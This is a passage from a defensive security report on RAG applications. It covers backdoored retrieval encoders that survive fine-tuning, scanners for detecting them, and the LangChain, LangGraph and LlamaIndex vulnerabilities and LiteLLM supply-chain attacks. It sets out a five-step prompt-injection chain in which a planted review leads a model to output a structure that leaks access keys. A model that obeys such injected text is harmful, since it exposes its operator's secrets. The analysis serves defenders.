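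Neither method closed the gap between the encoder's F1 on clean and triggered questions. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need evidence from several documents, the gap was 28.37 points before treatment and 28.64 to 30.05 afterwards. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, it was still 23.12 to 24.10 points after treatment. These results are for the versions that did best on triggered questions, so choosing another stopping point wouldn't have helped.

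Clean fine-tuning probably fails to remove the backdoor because it lowers only L_clean, the loss on ordinary questions. In the two-number example of the previous section, the honest and backdoored encoders have the same L_clean, so training on clean questions doesn't favor the honest one. Fine-tuning can even widen the gap between clean and triggered F1. On HotpotQA, fine-tuning without pruning raised clean F1 from 53.99 to 55.51, while triggered F1 slipped from 25.62 to 25.46.

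For the shop's Portuguese branch, fine-tuning a little-known encoder on customers' questions could improve its ordinary results but leave a backdoor almost untouched. The better results might make the developer trust the encoder more. If she then published her version, other people would probably download the backdoor with it.

Xu and colleagues also adapted a purification method from image classification. The defender adds her own backdoor and then trains it away, hoping the attacker's backdoor will disappear too. In one variant, the defender's backdoor worked on 100% of a set of training examples after the first step and on none after the second. The attacker's backdoor survived, and F1 on questions with the attacker's trigger ended slightly lower than before. A defender can apparently remove a backdoor if she knows its trigger, but a developer who downloads an encoder doesn't know the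 attacker's trigger. Xu and colleagues add that the method was not designed for retrieval, and a better adaptation might be more effective.

*RAGLeak* (2026) reports a backdoor that also survives clean fine-tuning, apparently in the generator of a RAG system. *Poison-then-Hide* describes an attack on image encoders in which fine-tuning activates the backdoor. If a developer seriously suspects that an encoder has a backdoor, replacing the encoder and rebuilding the index is safer than trying to remove the backdoor.

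### Checks for a small team

A small team can run several checks on its own corpus, but only some of them have results behind them.

| Check | Evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Add harmless words to real questions and compare results | Xu and colleagues tested it on backdoored encoders | Triggers that don't occur in the questions |
| Scan the weights with AMDET | Wang and colleagues tested it on CLIP-type encoders | Topics or single questions as triggers |
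| Look for documents returned for unrelated questions | Tested on planted documents; only plausible for backdoored encoders | Attacks that favour no particular document |
| Compare rankings with another encoder or keyword search | Only plausible | Triggers that nobody tries |

#### Comparing rankings

The developer could run the same questions through an encoder from an unrelated publisher and compare the top results. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compares 19 encoders in this way, using the Jaccard similarity of their result lists A and B:

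J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of documents in both lists divided by the number in either.

Disagreement between two encoders is, by itself, weak evidence of a backdoor. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) compares three encoders and finds that any two share only about half of their top 50 results. The developer would therefore have to look for a sudden drop in overlap. If two encoders normally share five of their top ten documents but share none when she adds a certain word to a query, she should read what the suspect encoder returned.

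She could take the words from customers' questions and the shop's product list. Testing each of 2,000 words on 50 questions would take 100,000 searches per encoder, which a small encoder could probably finish overnight. This might catch a single-word trigger, but not a trigger that consists of grammar mistakes or one chosen question. Rewording questions before the search doesn't offer much protection either. When a language model did this, Dai and colleagues still got their false answer more than 81% of the time.

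The developer could also compare the encoder's results with those of keyword search. BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a question, has no trained weights in which to hide a backdoor. *RAGuard* (2026) reports that planted texts aimed at encoders almost never succeeded against BM25, even when they made up 30% of the collection. This supports using BM25 as an independent check, although the experiment didn't involve a backdoored encoder. Keyword search also misses relevant documents that use different words from the question, so it will probably often disagree with the encoder for harmless reasons.

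#### Documents that turn up everywhere

A hub is a document that appears in the results for many unrelated questions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala et al., 2026) describes an open-source scanner that runs thousands of searches, counts how often each document appears, and compares each count with the median. The paper reports that planted hubs appear in 20 to 50% of searches or more, and normal documents in 2 to 5%.

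Habler and colleagues planted ten malicious hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. Nine were among the scanner's ten most suspicious items, and all ten were among the top 20. Hubs limited to one topic were harder to find. In a test with 15 harmless hubs and ten malicious ones, the harmless hubs took all the top places. The scanner found all ten malicious hubs once the researchers restricted the searches to the right topic.

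Harmless hubs are common enough to cause problems. *HypRAG* (2026) reports that an untampered encoder never retrieved 97% of a collection of 100,000 passages in 6,980 searches. With ten results per search, at least 30% of the passages had to go unused, but hubs caused the rest.

An ordinary scan might miss the cathedral backdoor, because the article appears in results for questions without the trigger at a rate within Habler and colleagues' normal range. That rate would still be odd for one article about a cathedral in a corpus as large as Wikipedia, but in the shop's small corpus a popular help page could easily appear more often. The scanner's default searches also start from documents already in the index, so they may never activate a trigger that customers type.

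The developer could instead group real questions by the words they contain and count the results for each group. The cathedral article would then appear for nearly every question containing "author". A similar topic-by-topic scan worked for Habler and colleagues, but they didn't try it on a backdoored encoder. Grouping questions this way also wouldn't help much against Xu and colleagues' simplest attack, which can return a different irrelevant passage for each question.

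## Security flaws in LangChain and LlamaIndex

Even if the shop's encoder is genuine and nobody has altered its packages, an unintentional bug in LangChain can expose the shop's access keys to a stranger. An orchestration library runs with the assistant's permissions and can read those keys, which developers often keep in environment variables (named settings that the operating system passes to a program). The library also handles text from many people, including old conversations that it rebuilds from storage.

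The library treats some of this data as instructions. For example, a saved conversation lists the objects to recreate, and a model's answer can name a tool to run. Some features ask the model to write Python code and then run it. This causes problems when text from an untrusted source ends up where the library reads its instructions. Web developers have made the same kind of mistake for decades, but in these frameworks a language model can also carry the untrusted text into the instructions.

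### The "lc" key

The most serious LangChain flaw of this kind is CVE-2025-68664, which was in langchain-core, the package that every current version of LangChain depends on. Cyata (2025), a company that secures AI agents, reported it to LangChain on 4 December 2025 and suggests that it had gone unnoticed for two and a half years.

LangChain often converts its objects to plain data, for example to store a conversation. It writes each object as a dictionary (a set of named entries) with an "lc" entry that marks it as a LangChain object. When LangChain reads the data back, it rebuilds an object from every dictionary with an "lc" entry and leaves other dictionaries unchanged.

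This works only if no other data can contain an "lc" entry. The functions that write the data, dumps() and dumpd(), did not escape such entries in users' data by wrapping them so that they would be read as ordinary data. As a result, load() and loads() treated a user's dictionary with an "lc" entry as one of LangChain's own.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which contains LangChain's advisory, describes two ways an attacker could exploit this. The attacker could format a dictionary as a secret that names an environment variable, and load() would by default replace the dictionary with the variable's value, such as the shop's provider key. The attacker could also use a dictionary to describe an object, which load() would create with the attacker's settings if the object's class was on an approved list.

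Most approved classes did nothing harmful when created, but Cyata found one, for Amazon's Bedrock model service, that sent a web request as soon as it was created. An attacker could choose where the request went and have LangChain include a secret in it, such as a key, without needing to see any of the assistant's answers. This probably works only if LangChain's Amazon package is installed, and the shop has no reason to install it.

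### How a model's answer can carry the structure

An outsider can't normally pass data straight to load(). The advisory and Cyata both describe the model's own output as the most common route. Suppose the shop's assistant also searches customer reviews and keeps a history of each conversation. An attack could then go as follows:

1. The attacker posts a review containing a prompt injection that asks the model to include a certain structure in its reply.
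2. The assistant retrieves the review, the model complies, and the structure ends up in one of the extra fields that LangChain keeps with each reply.
3. LangChain writes the reply to the conversation history without escaping the structure.
4. When LangChain reads the history back, it replaces the structure with the shop's key or creates the attacker's object.
5. The key leaves the server in a later answer or in a web request.

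The developer in this example never calls load() directly. The advisory lists twelve affected uses, including message history, some caches and an older version of the feature that streams replies to the user's screen. The newer version is not affected.

Several of these steps could fail. Cyata gives no figure for how often a model will produce the right structure in the right field. If the key appears only in another customer's conversation, the attacker who wrote the review does not receive it. To get it, the attacker would have to ask the question personally or use an object that sends the key out.

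Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* also warns that attackers can run code of their choice, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they can steal keys. An attacker could make LangChain rebuild a prompt template written in Jinja, which can run Python code when an application fills it in. Cyata did not confirm that an attacker could run code this way, and it found no way to do so through load() alone.

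### Two rounds of fixes

LangChain released fixed versions, 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, about three weeks after Cyata's report. The serialization functions now escape "lc" entries. By default, load() now accepts fewer classes, rejects Jinja templates and doesn't read environment variables. That last change alone would have stopped the simplest theft of keys. LangChain, which had never paid more than $125 for a report, paid Cyata $4,000.

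Some developers can't easily install the fix. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists every version of langchain-core before 0.3.81 as affected, so the 0.1 and 0.2 series have no safe release. LangChain 0.1.11, which dates from the 0.1 series, was still among the most downloaded versions on pepy.tech in late 2026. Developers who depend on it probably have to move to a newer series and rewrite some of their code.

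Developers who upgraded in December had to upgrade again in May 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) explains that some older parts of LangChain still made load() accept every class that LangChain trusted, overriding the stricter default. The new releases, 0.3.85 and 1.3.3, fixed this and a gap that left some dictionaries unescaped.

Exploiting this second flaw requires more conditions. The application must accept structured data from users, such as JSON, and pass it to LangChain without reducing it to a fixed form. The attacker's nested dictionaries must survive in LangChain's record of the run, and the application must use one of the features that later reload that record. The shop's assistant accepts each question as plain text, so this flaw is unlikely to affect it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) includes a 27 May assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation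 as "none".

### The three flaws of March 2026

The "lc" flaw was also one of three in LangChain and LangGraph that Cyera publicised together in March 2026. The Hacker News reported the severity scores and fixed versions.

| Flaw | Severity | What an attacker can reach | What the attacker has to control | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34070 | 7.5 | Files on the server | A prompt template that the application loads | langchain-core 1.2.22 |
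| CVE-2025-68664 | 9.3 | Secrets in environment variables | Data that LangChain writes and reads back | langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| CVE-2025-67644 | 7.3 | Saved conversations | The filter in a search of saved states | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |

Each of these flaws requires the application to use a certain feature with data from an outsider, so The Hacker News overstated the risk when it wrote that attackers could extract data from any company's LangChain deployment. The file-reading flaw, for instance, is in the legacy load_prompt functions, according to VPN Central's *LangChain and LangGraph flaws can expose files, secrets, and chat data*. A specially written template could make these functions open files they were not meant to read. The shop's developer writes her prompts in her own code, so a customer cannot tamper with a template.

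The announcement date is also a little misleading, because fixes for the "lc" flaw and the LangGraph flaw had been available since December 2025. Anyone who had installed them had only the file-reading flaw left to fix.

### From a search filter to control of the server

The LangGraph flaw became more serious in combination with another one. LangGraph extends LangChain for assistants that work through several steps and need to remember where they are. It saves the assistant's state after each step through a component called a checkpointer. (These saved states have nothing to do with model checkpoints.)

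Suppose the shop moves its assistant to LangGraph and keeps the saved states in SQLite, a small database. The developer then adds a page where customers can search their past conversations. Each saved state has labels, such as a user name, and the page sends LangGraph a filter containing a label's name and the value to look for.

*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes how an attacker could use such a page to take over the server. Yarden Porat, who had also found the "lc" flaw, published it at the security company Check Point. LangGraph safely sent the label's value to the database separately from the query, but it inserted the label's name directly into the query text. A user who could choose the name could therefore add their own database commands through SQL injection, one of the oldest flaws in web applications.

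This let the attacker make the database return a fake saved state alongside the real ones, and LangGraph then rebuilt the fake state as if it were its own. LangGraph stores states in MessagePack, a format that normally holds only data, but it had added an extension that could import and call any function on the machine, much as pickle does. The fake state could therefore run commands on the shop's server.

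The attack works only if the shop hosts LangGraph itself, stores states through the SQLite or Redis checkpointer, and lets users control the filter it passes to get_state_history(), the function that searches old states. LangChain's hosted service uses PostgreSQL instead and was not vulnerable. The shop would also have been safe if its page had offered a fixed list of labels and let customers type only the values.

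Porat reported the flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite injection on 10 December, which stopped the attack chain for SQLite users, and fixed the same mistake in the Redis checkpointer on 20 February 2026. It fixed the unsafe rebuilding of states on 5 March. Until then, someone who could write to the database by other means could presumably still run code. All three Python fixes had been available for more than three months when Porat published the details in June. The Hacker News (2026) lists a separate fix, version 1.0.1, for the JavaScript Redis package.

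According to a press text on Biuroprasowe.pl, an attacker could find access keys, conversations, customer records and support tickets on such a server, and possibly a way into the rest of the company's network.

Neither Cyata nor Porat reports an attack on a real application. Attackers have been much quicker to exploit Langflow, a separate product for building AI applications. The Hacker News reported that they began using one Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure in March 2026, and *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) describes attacks on another. Both flaws let an outsider run code on the server without logging in. An attacker can scan the internet for Langflow servers and try the same request on each, but to use a LangChain flaw, they must first work out how a particular application uses the library. That probably makes mass attacks on LangChain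 applications less attractive, although it offers little protection to a company that has been specifically targeted.

### Pickle files and model-written code in LlamaIndex

Two of LlamaIndex's flaws come from pickle files, whose danger is easy to miss when they don't contain a model.

Suppose the shop's developer uses LlamaIndex, and another team sends her a folder with a finished index. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-85* (2026) describes CVE-2024-14021, a flaw in BGEM3Index, LlamaIndex's class for indexes built with the bge-m3 encoder. Its loading function opened a pickle file in the folder without checking it, so whoever prepared the folder could run code on her machine, even though she would probably think of the index as a collection of texts and vectors. The flaw has a severity score of 7.8, and OSV lists 0.11.7 as the first fixed version.

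The other pickle flaw was in a component with a more misleading name, LlamaIndex's JsonPickleSerializer, which saved and rebuilt objects. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1564* (2026), it tried pickle first. Anyone who could supply the stored data could therefore run code. A developer might reasonably expect it to use JSON, a format that holds only data, and to turn to pickle only when JSON wasn't enough.

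LlamaIndex responded to this flaw, CVE-2025-3108, by renaming the component to PickleSerializer in version 0.12.41 and adding a warning to the documentation. The component still uses pickle. OSV gives the flaw a score of only 5.0 and describes it as incomplete documentation, even though, according to the same entry, an attacker could take over the whole system. The entry's description gives 0.12.27 as the first affected version, but its list of affected versions goes back to 0.11.15, so it is safer to assume that the versions in between are affected.

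The third flaw, CVE-2024-3271, involved code written by the language model. If a user asks for the average price in a table, the model can write a line of Python to calculate it, and the application can run that line. An attacker may be able to word a question so that the model writes harmful code instead. LlamaIndex's safe_eval function was supposed to prevent this by rejecting any code that contained an underscore, because the usual ways of escaping a restricted Python environment rely on names with underscores.

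OSV's *PYSEC-2026-396* (2026) explains that attackers could run commands on the server using code that contained no underscore. The flaw scored 9.8, and LlamaIndex fixed it in version 0.10.24. Filters of this kind are hard to get right because an attacker needs only one piece of harmful code that the developer didn't foresee. *run-llama / llama_index*, the project's page on Huntr, a site that rewards people for reporting flaws, shows that researchers were still submitting bypasses of safe_eval and the related safe_exec in December 2025. Huntr marked those reports as duplicates, so they may all describe a problem the maintainers already knew about.

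### Prompts, agents and packs from strangers

Developers also borrow prompts, which they may not think of as software. LangChain's parent company runs LangSmith Hub, where people share them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026), an advisory for LangSmith's own library, recommends treating prompts as "executable configuration".

A shared prompt can include settings for the model that will answer it, including the address of the server to contact. If the publisher has entered the address of their own server, the shop's assistant will send them customers' questions and the retrieved passages, and possibly the shop's provider key. The publisher could forward each request to the real provider so that the answers look normal. Noma Security had found and publicised a similar problem in 2025, in which an agent shared on the hub could route a user's model traffic through the publisher's server.

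An attacker can exploit this flaw, CVE-2026-45134, only if a developer downloads a public prompt from an untrustworthy or compromised account and uses it without checking its contents. The risk increases if the developer also requests the prompt's model settings, because LangSmith's library then rebuilds more kinds of objects. The library doesn't request these settings by default. Since version 0.8.0, the Python library has blocked downloads of public prompts unless the developer sets an option called dangerously_pull_public_prompt. The advisory tells developers to review the prompt itself before setting this option, and not to rely on the publisher's reputation.

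Prompts from the shop's own organisation do not need this option, but they can still be dangerous. An outsider who steals a LangSmith key with permission to edit those prompts can add a malicious address to them.

LlamaIndex has packs, ready-made application components that developers can download and adapt. Huntr lists CVE-2024-12909 in the pack FinanceChatLlamaPack as an SQL injection that let an attacker run code. It rated the flaw critical and shows a $1,500 reward. Developers who had copied the pack into their own projects would also have had to fix their copies, since updating LlamaIndex doesn't change copied code.

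Huntr lists two other reports about packs, both marked "informative" and given no reward. One says that a developer could download and install packs from an untrusted address, and the other says that a malicious file could run code through a pack for reading tables. A mistake in an official pack evidently counted as a vulnerability, but the risk of choosing an untrustworthy pack seems to have been left to the developer.

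### A disputed fix in LlamaIndex

A complaint from May 2026 involves the same question of responsibility. Ponte (2026), in *Infrastructure Compromise*, claims that LlamaIndex quietly fixed a critical flaw without giving it a CVE number. According to Ponte, llama-index-core up to version 0.14.19 wrote files to any folder it was given, without checking that the location was permitted. If a language model supplied the folder's name, an attacker could manipulate the model into overwriting the library's own code.

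Ponte reported this through Huntr on 27 March 2026, and the vendor classified it as "Not Applicable". According to Ponte, the maintainers replied that a fixed list of filenames already prevented the attack, and that securing the surrounding environment was the user's responsibility. Ponte objects that the list restricts a file's name but not the folder it goes into.

A week later, version 0.14.20 removed the file containing the disputed code, and the description mentioned only clean-up. Ponte considers this a hidden security fix. Because the issue has no CVE number, tools that check an application's packages against lists of known flaws would not warn people running older versions.

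The removal fits Ponte's account, but maintainers also delete code for ordinary reasons. Part of the timeline is also inconsistent. Ponte dates a later correction to 3 May but says it reached LlamaIndex through a package version that LlamaIndex had required since 20 April.

Ponte's printed test script passes the dangerous folder directly to the function and replaces the file-writing step with a dummy. This supports the claim that the function doesn't check the folder, but it doesn't show how a customer or a model could choose that folder in an ordinary application. Ponte also provides recordings in which the library's own code gets overwritten. Even so, Ponte's maximum severity score of 10.0 assumes that an outsider can reach the function over a network without logging in, and whether that is possible depends entirely on the application.

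### Who should make the defaults safe

The maintainers reasonably argue that they owe users accurate documentation, and that users are responsible for what they pass to the library. Python's own function for opening files will also overwrite whatever file its caller names, and nobody treats that as a vulnerability in Python. Some developers want a library that loads pickle files or runs model-written code, and only they know whether their data comes from a colleague or a stranger. If every powerful function had a CVE number, developers would receive so many warnings that they might ignore the important ones. The renaming of JsonPickleSerializer fits the maintainers' argument.

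The opposing view is that a library should be safe as installed and should make developers ask explicitly for anything dangerous. People use these libraries to avoid dealing with the details. A developer who turns on message history has no reason to suspect that LangChain might read her access keys from the environment while restoring a conversation, so she can't take precautions.

LangChain has moved towards this second view. After the "lc" flaw, it changed load()'s defaults, even though it acknowledged that this would break some existing applications. The warning in the name dangerously_pull_public_prompt serves the same purpose. For prompts within an organisation, however, LangSmith's advisory describes a "shared responsibility model", under which customers must protect their own keys and review their own prompts. That division seems fair, since LangSmith can't tell whether the person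 using a key is its owner or has stolen it.

LlamaIndex's position is harder to establish. Huntr's list shows rewards for 26 reports and marks roughly twice as many as "informative", but it does not show who chose each label. Some of the reports may be poor, because a site that pays for flaws attracts people who submit anything that looks dangerous. The labels have also changed over time. One report about running code through safe_exec earned $1,500 in April 2024, while another about code injection in safe_exec was marked only "informative" in June 2025. Reports of what appears to be the flaw in loading a BGEM3Index were marked "informative" in November 2024 and "not applicable" in October 2025, but the flaw still received a CVE entry in January 2026. Neither label proves that a feature is safe to use with untrusted data.

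It might be fairer to divide responsibility according to whether the developer could have seen the danger in her own code. She could not have seen the "lc" flaw there, and the name of a function that loads an index does not suggest that it might run a program, so the library's maintainers should be responsible for both. She bears more of the responsibility if she chooses a component called PickleSerializer or lets a model decide where to write files. Explicit warnings can still fail if developers copy the dangerous option along with the rest of an example, as with trust_remote_code.

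## Malicious releases of software packages

A developer who keeps LangChain fully patched can still install harmful code, because an attacker may publish the next version of another package her application needs. Installers select packages by name and version number and can't distinguish a maintainer's upload from an attacker's. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway that connects the shop's assistant to its generator.

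### How a genuine package turns malicious overnight

A registry such as PyPI accepts a new version from anyone with valid credentials for the project. An attacker can upload a malicious version with a stolen publishing token, or take control of the release pipeline, the automated process that builds and publishes each version, and use it to publish one. The attacker can add a small amount of code to the genuine package and leave the rest unchanged, so applications that install it seem to work as before.

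Pinning helps because PyPI doesn't let anyone replace a published file, so the attacker needs a new version number. If the shop's package list allows LiteLLM 1.80 or later and an attacker has just published a malicious 1.82.7, the shop's build server installs it at the next build, even though nobody there decided to upgrade. If the list specifies exactly 1.82.6, the server won't install the new version.

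A project may not list LiteLLM as a dependency and still install it, because another package can bring it in. Most of the packages that depended on LiteLLM in March 2026 would have accepted the malicious versions.

### Code that runs on import or whenever Python starts

Python runs the statements in a module (a file of code) as soon as a program imports it. Malicious statements in the module therefore run before the program calls any of the package's functions, but they don't run if no program imports the module.

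A .pth file removes this limitation. Each time Python starts, it reads the .pth files in the folder that holds installed packages. These files normally list extra folders where Python should look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with the word "import". A package can include a .pth file whose code runs whenever any Python program starts in that environment, even one that never uses the package. A file named sitecustomize.py has much the same effect, because Python tries to import a module with that name at every start.

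Attackers used both approaches in 2026:

| Release | Where the malicious code was | What started it |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | The gateway's server module | Importing that module |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | The same module and a .pth file | Any start of Python |
| mistralai 2.4.6 | Mistral AI's Python library | Importing the library |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | A .pth file and sitecustomize.py | Any start of Python |

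HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program imported the proxy module, which runs LiteLLM as a separate server. An application that used LiteLLM only as a library and never loaded that module was probably not affected by 1.82.7, but it would have been affected by 1.82.8.

The .pth method is particularly dangerous on a build server, which may install the shop's packages to run a few tests without ever starting the assistant. The first test starts Python, which runs the malicious code, and that code can then read any passwords and keys the build server uses to publish the shop's software.

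It also makes an infection harder to investigate. In March, LiteLLM told users to check their version with pip, Python's package installer. Pip is itself a Python program, so the check would have run the malicious code again on a machine with version 1.82.8. After the October attack, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company recommended deleting the malicious files from the command line before using pip.

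### The LiteLLM releases of March 2026

The March attack began with Trivy, a popular open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a compromised version of Trivy, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026).

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* found that the script always installed the newest version of Trivy, with no checksum to verify the file. The compromised scanner could read the machine's settings, including the tokens for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. Users who installed LiteLLM without fixing a version were soon exposed in the same way.

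LiteLLM's own *Security Update* (2026) is a little more cautious. It describes Trivy as the believed origin of the attack and suggests that the attacker used a maintainer's PyPI account to upload the packages directly, bypassing the official pipeline. This is consistent with the Python advisory that Openwall (2026) reproduces, which attributes the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 followed soon after. Both versions searched the machine for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other servers. They encrypted what they found and sent it to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own, so anyone monitoring network traffic could easily have mistaken this for the package's normal activity.

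A mistake by the attackers helped expose the attack. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a user named McMahon found his computer frozen shortly after Python started. The .pth file in version 1.82.8 launched a second Python process to steal data. That process also read the .pth file when it started and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings, which spread to Reddit and Hacker News within an hour. An automated analysis by the Open Source Security Foundation also identified 1.82.8 as malicious. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) dates that report to 11:15 the same day.

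LiteLLM says that PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, which stopped further downloads. Snyk says they were on PyPI for about three hours. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted the packages by 16:00 UTC. LiteLLM asked everyone who had installed or upgraded it between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their version, a sensible precaution whichever figure is right.

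The attackers altered only LiteLLM's packages on PyPI, so reading its source code on GitHub would not have revealed the attack. LiteLLM compared its older releases, back to 1.78.0, with the matching source code and found them clean. It also brought in Google's Mandiant security team to investigate. On 30 March it announced version 1.83.0, built by a new pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks.

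### The 153-gigabyte archive

The extent of the theft became clearer in August, when the security company Hudson Rock obtained an archive of stolen data. Help Net Security reports that the archive held 433,909 files. Hudson Rock attributed 118,829 of them, which contained data copied from build machines, to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. The screenshots it published show access keys for cloud services and AI providers, captured while companies' build pipelines were running.

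CloudSEK analysed a separate set of about 434,000 files and found almost the same number of exposed organisations, close to 2,500. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he had confirmed with several victims that the data was genuine. There is good evidence, then, that the theft was real and large.

The figures are imprecise. Hudson Rock's co-founder, Alon Gal, cited over 430,000 "instances" in which the attackers harvested secrets, but that is roughly the number of files. The attributed files average 48 per domain, and one busy build server could account for many of them. Some files may also come from the Trivy attack, since Snyk says the malicious Trivy release carried the same credential-stealing code.

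Matching files to owners is difficult too. One file contained an email address that pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but its server names belonged to AdsWizz, a SiriusXM subsidiary. Many other files contain passwords and keys but nothing that identifies the company. The true number of exposed organisations could therefore be higher than 2,488.

CloudSEK stresses that an exposed organisation has not necessarily suffered a break-in. A company that replaced its keys on 24 March may have lost nothing, but one that never knew it had installed LiteLLM might have left its exposed keys in use until August.

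### The worm of May 2026

TeamPCP used credentials from one project to attack the next. A package-registry worm automates this. It searches an infected machine for publishing credentials, uses them to release infected versions of other packages, and infects the machines of people who install them.

On 11 May 2026 the security company Aikido discovered a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud. According to LiteLLM (2026), it reached more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. Its victims included Mistral AI, which develops language models, and Guardrails AI, whose library checks language model output.

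The malicious version of Mistral's library, mistralai 2.4.6, ran its code when a program imported it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the May attack lists a file called transformers.pyz among the traces to look for on Linux machines. An administrator might well mistake this file for part of Hugging Face's transformers library. LiteLLM advised treating every secret on a machine as stolen if a program there had imported the infected version.

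LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends web requests directly to Mistral's service instead of using Mistral's library. The shop would have avoided the infected package if it had used Mistral's models through LiteLLM. Using fewer packages reduces this kind of exposure, but the shop would have had to rely on LiteLLM, which had been compromised seven weeks earlier.

Some of the worm's malicious releases carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of where and how a package was built. An attacker who gets malicious code into a project's genuine build pipeline doesn't need to forge a signature, because the pipeline builds the package as usual and produces an accurate record of the build.

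### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

IT-Administrator lists the safeguards LiteLLM had added to prevent a second attack. LiteLLM published releases from a private repository through PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which lets PyPI accept uploads from one particular pipeline. It also signed its Docker images, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could approve a release. These measures would have made it much harder to repeat the March attack with a stolen PyPI token.

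The second attacker took over the pipeline instead. The latest findings on how this happened come from LiteLLM's investigation, published on 23 October and quoted in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM had accidentally put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the company's Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents.

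The team quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the upload and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but it never cancelled the master key. That key worked for another 136 days, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it during that time.

On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed the token to propose code changes, but it belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so it gave the attacker control of all the organisation's repositories. That evening the attacker ran workflows that collected the tokens of two more engineers, then deleted the records of those runs.

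The attacker published nothing for eleven days. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to release bug fixes more often. The change let any two engineers start and approve a release without the office laptop, and the attacker already had two engineers' tokens.

This timing suggests that the old rule had been an obstacle, but doesn't prove it. The attacker may have needed the time to prepare the malware. An owner's token might also have been enough to change the approval rule, since it was enough to switch off other protections.

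On 21 October, between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, the attacker overrode those protections and pointed the release pipeline at their own repository, Berri-AI/litellm, instead of the genuine BerriAI/litellm. They used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39, and the Docker images followed seven minutes later. By 11:54 the attacker had also deleted the records of these runs.

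Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23, after it had been available for an hour and 44 minutes, more than twice LiteLLM's figure for March.

#### What the October malware did

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* describes malware built for macOS, Linux and Windows. One component stole credentials, including saved browser logins and the files that sign a developer into coding assistants such as Codex and Claude. It also tried to read the LiteLLM gateway's database, where a company may keep its keys for many AI providers. Socket, the security company that analysed the malware, cautions that this shows only what the attacker wanted to obtain.

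A second component regularly checked a file on GitHub for an address from which to download more code. The file was empty when Socket looked on 21 October, but the attacker could have added an address later.

According to the security company Wiz, the thieves were testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after data left victims' machines, to see which AI models they could reach. Wiz connects this with LLMjacking, in which criminals run language models at somebody else's expense. A developer who removed the package that evening but kept her old keys would still have been at risk.

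The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) repeats Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, which, like other download counts, is not a count of victims. Socket puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or about 237,000 in an hour and 44 minutes if spread evenly. On that rough estimate, the malicious version made up only about a fifth of downloads in that period. Most of the rest were presumably for applications that required an older version, through pinning or another version constraint.

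#### An explanation that LiteLLM withdrew

Early reports, including those by Help Net Security and IT-Administrator, gave a different cause. LiteLLM had found an unexpected user account in an internal copy of its gateway that was reachable from the internet. It believed the attacker had taken the GitHub tokens from that gateway's logs, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can leave them.

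LiteLLM now says that some of these early assumptions were wrong or incomplete and treats the account of 23 October as definitive. This attacker doesn't appear to have got in using tokens from logs, but the warning about logs could still be useful because LiteLLM had seen Claude Code put such tokens into text that a gateway may record.

### Why Docker protected users in March but not in October

Many companies run LiteLLM from a Docker image, a bundle that contains the program and everything it needs. The official image was safe during the March attack because LiteLLM built it from a list of exact package versions and did not rely on the compromised PyPI packages. Developers who built their own image during the attack and installed LiteLLM without specifying a version got the malicious code.

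In October the pipeline built the official image from the attacker's repository. Pinning an image's dependencies protects users only while its maintainers control the build, so it did not help once the attacker had altered LiteLLM itself.

Users could have protected themselves by pinning the image, because a Docker tag is a label that its publisher can normally move from one image to another. For just over two and a half hours, the tags v1.107.0, latest, main-latest and main-stable led to the malicious image. A server that restarted and fetched main-stable during that time would have received the malware, even if a cautious developer had chosen that tag because it sounds like the tested version. Setting the server to fetch v1.106.2, the last safe version, would have prevented this.

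LiteLLM's paying customers who used its private registry were unaffected in October.

### A signed release with the wrong source

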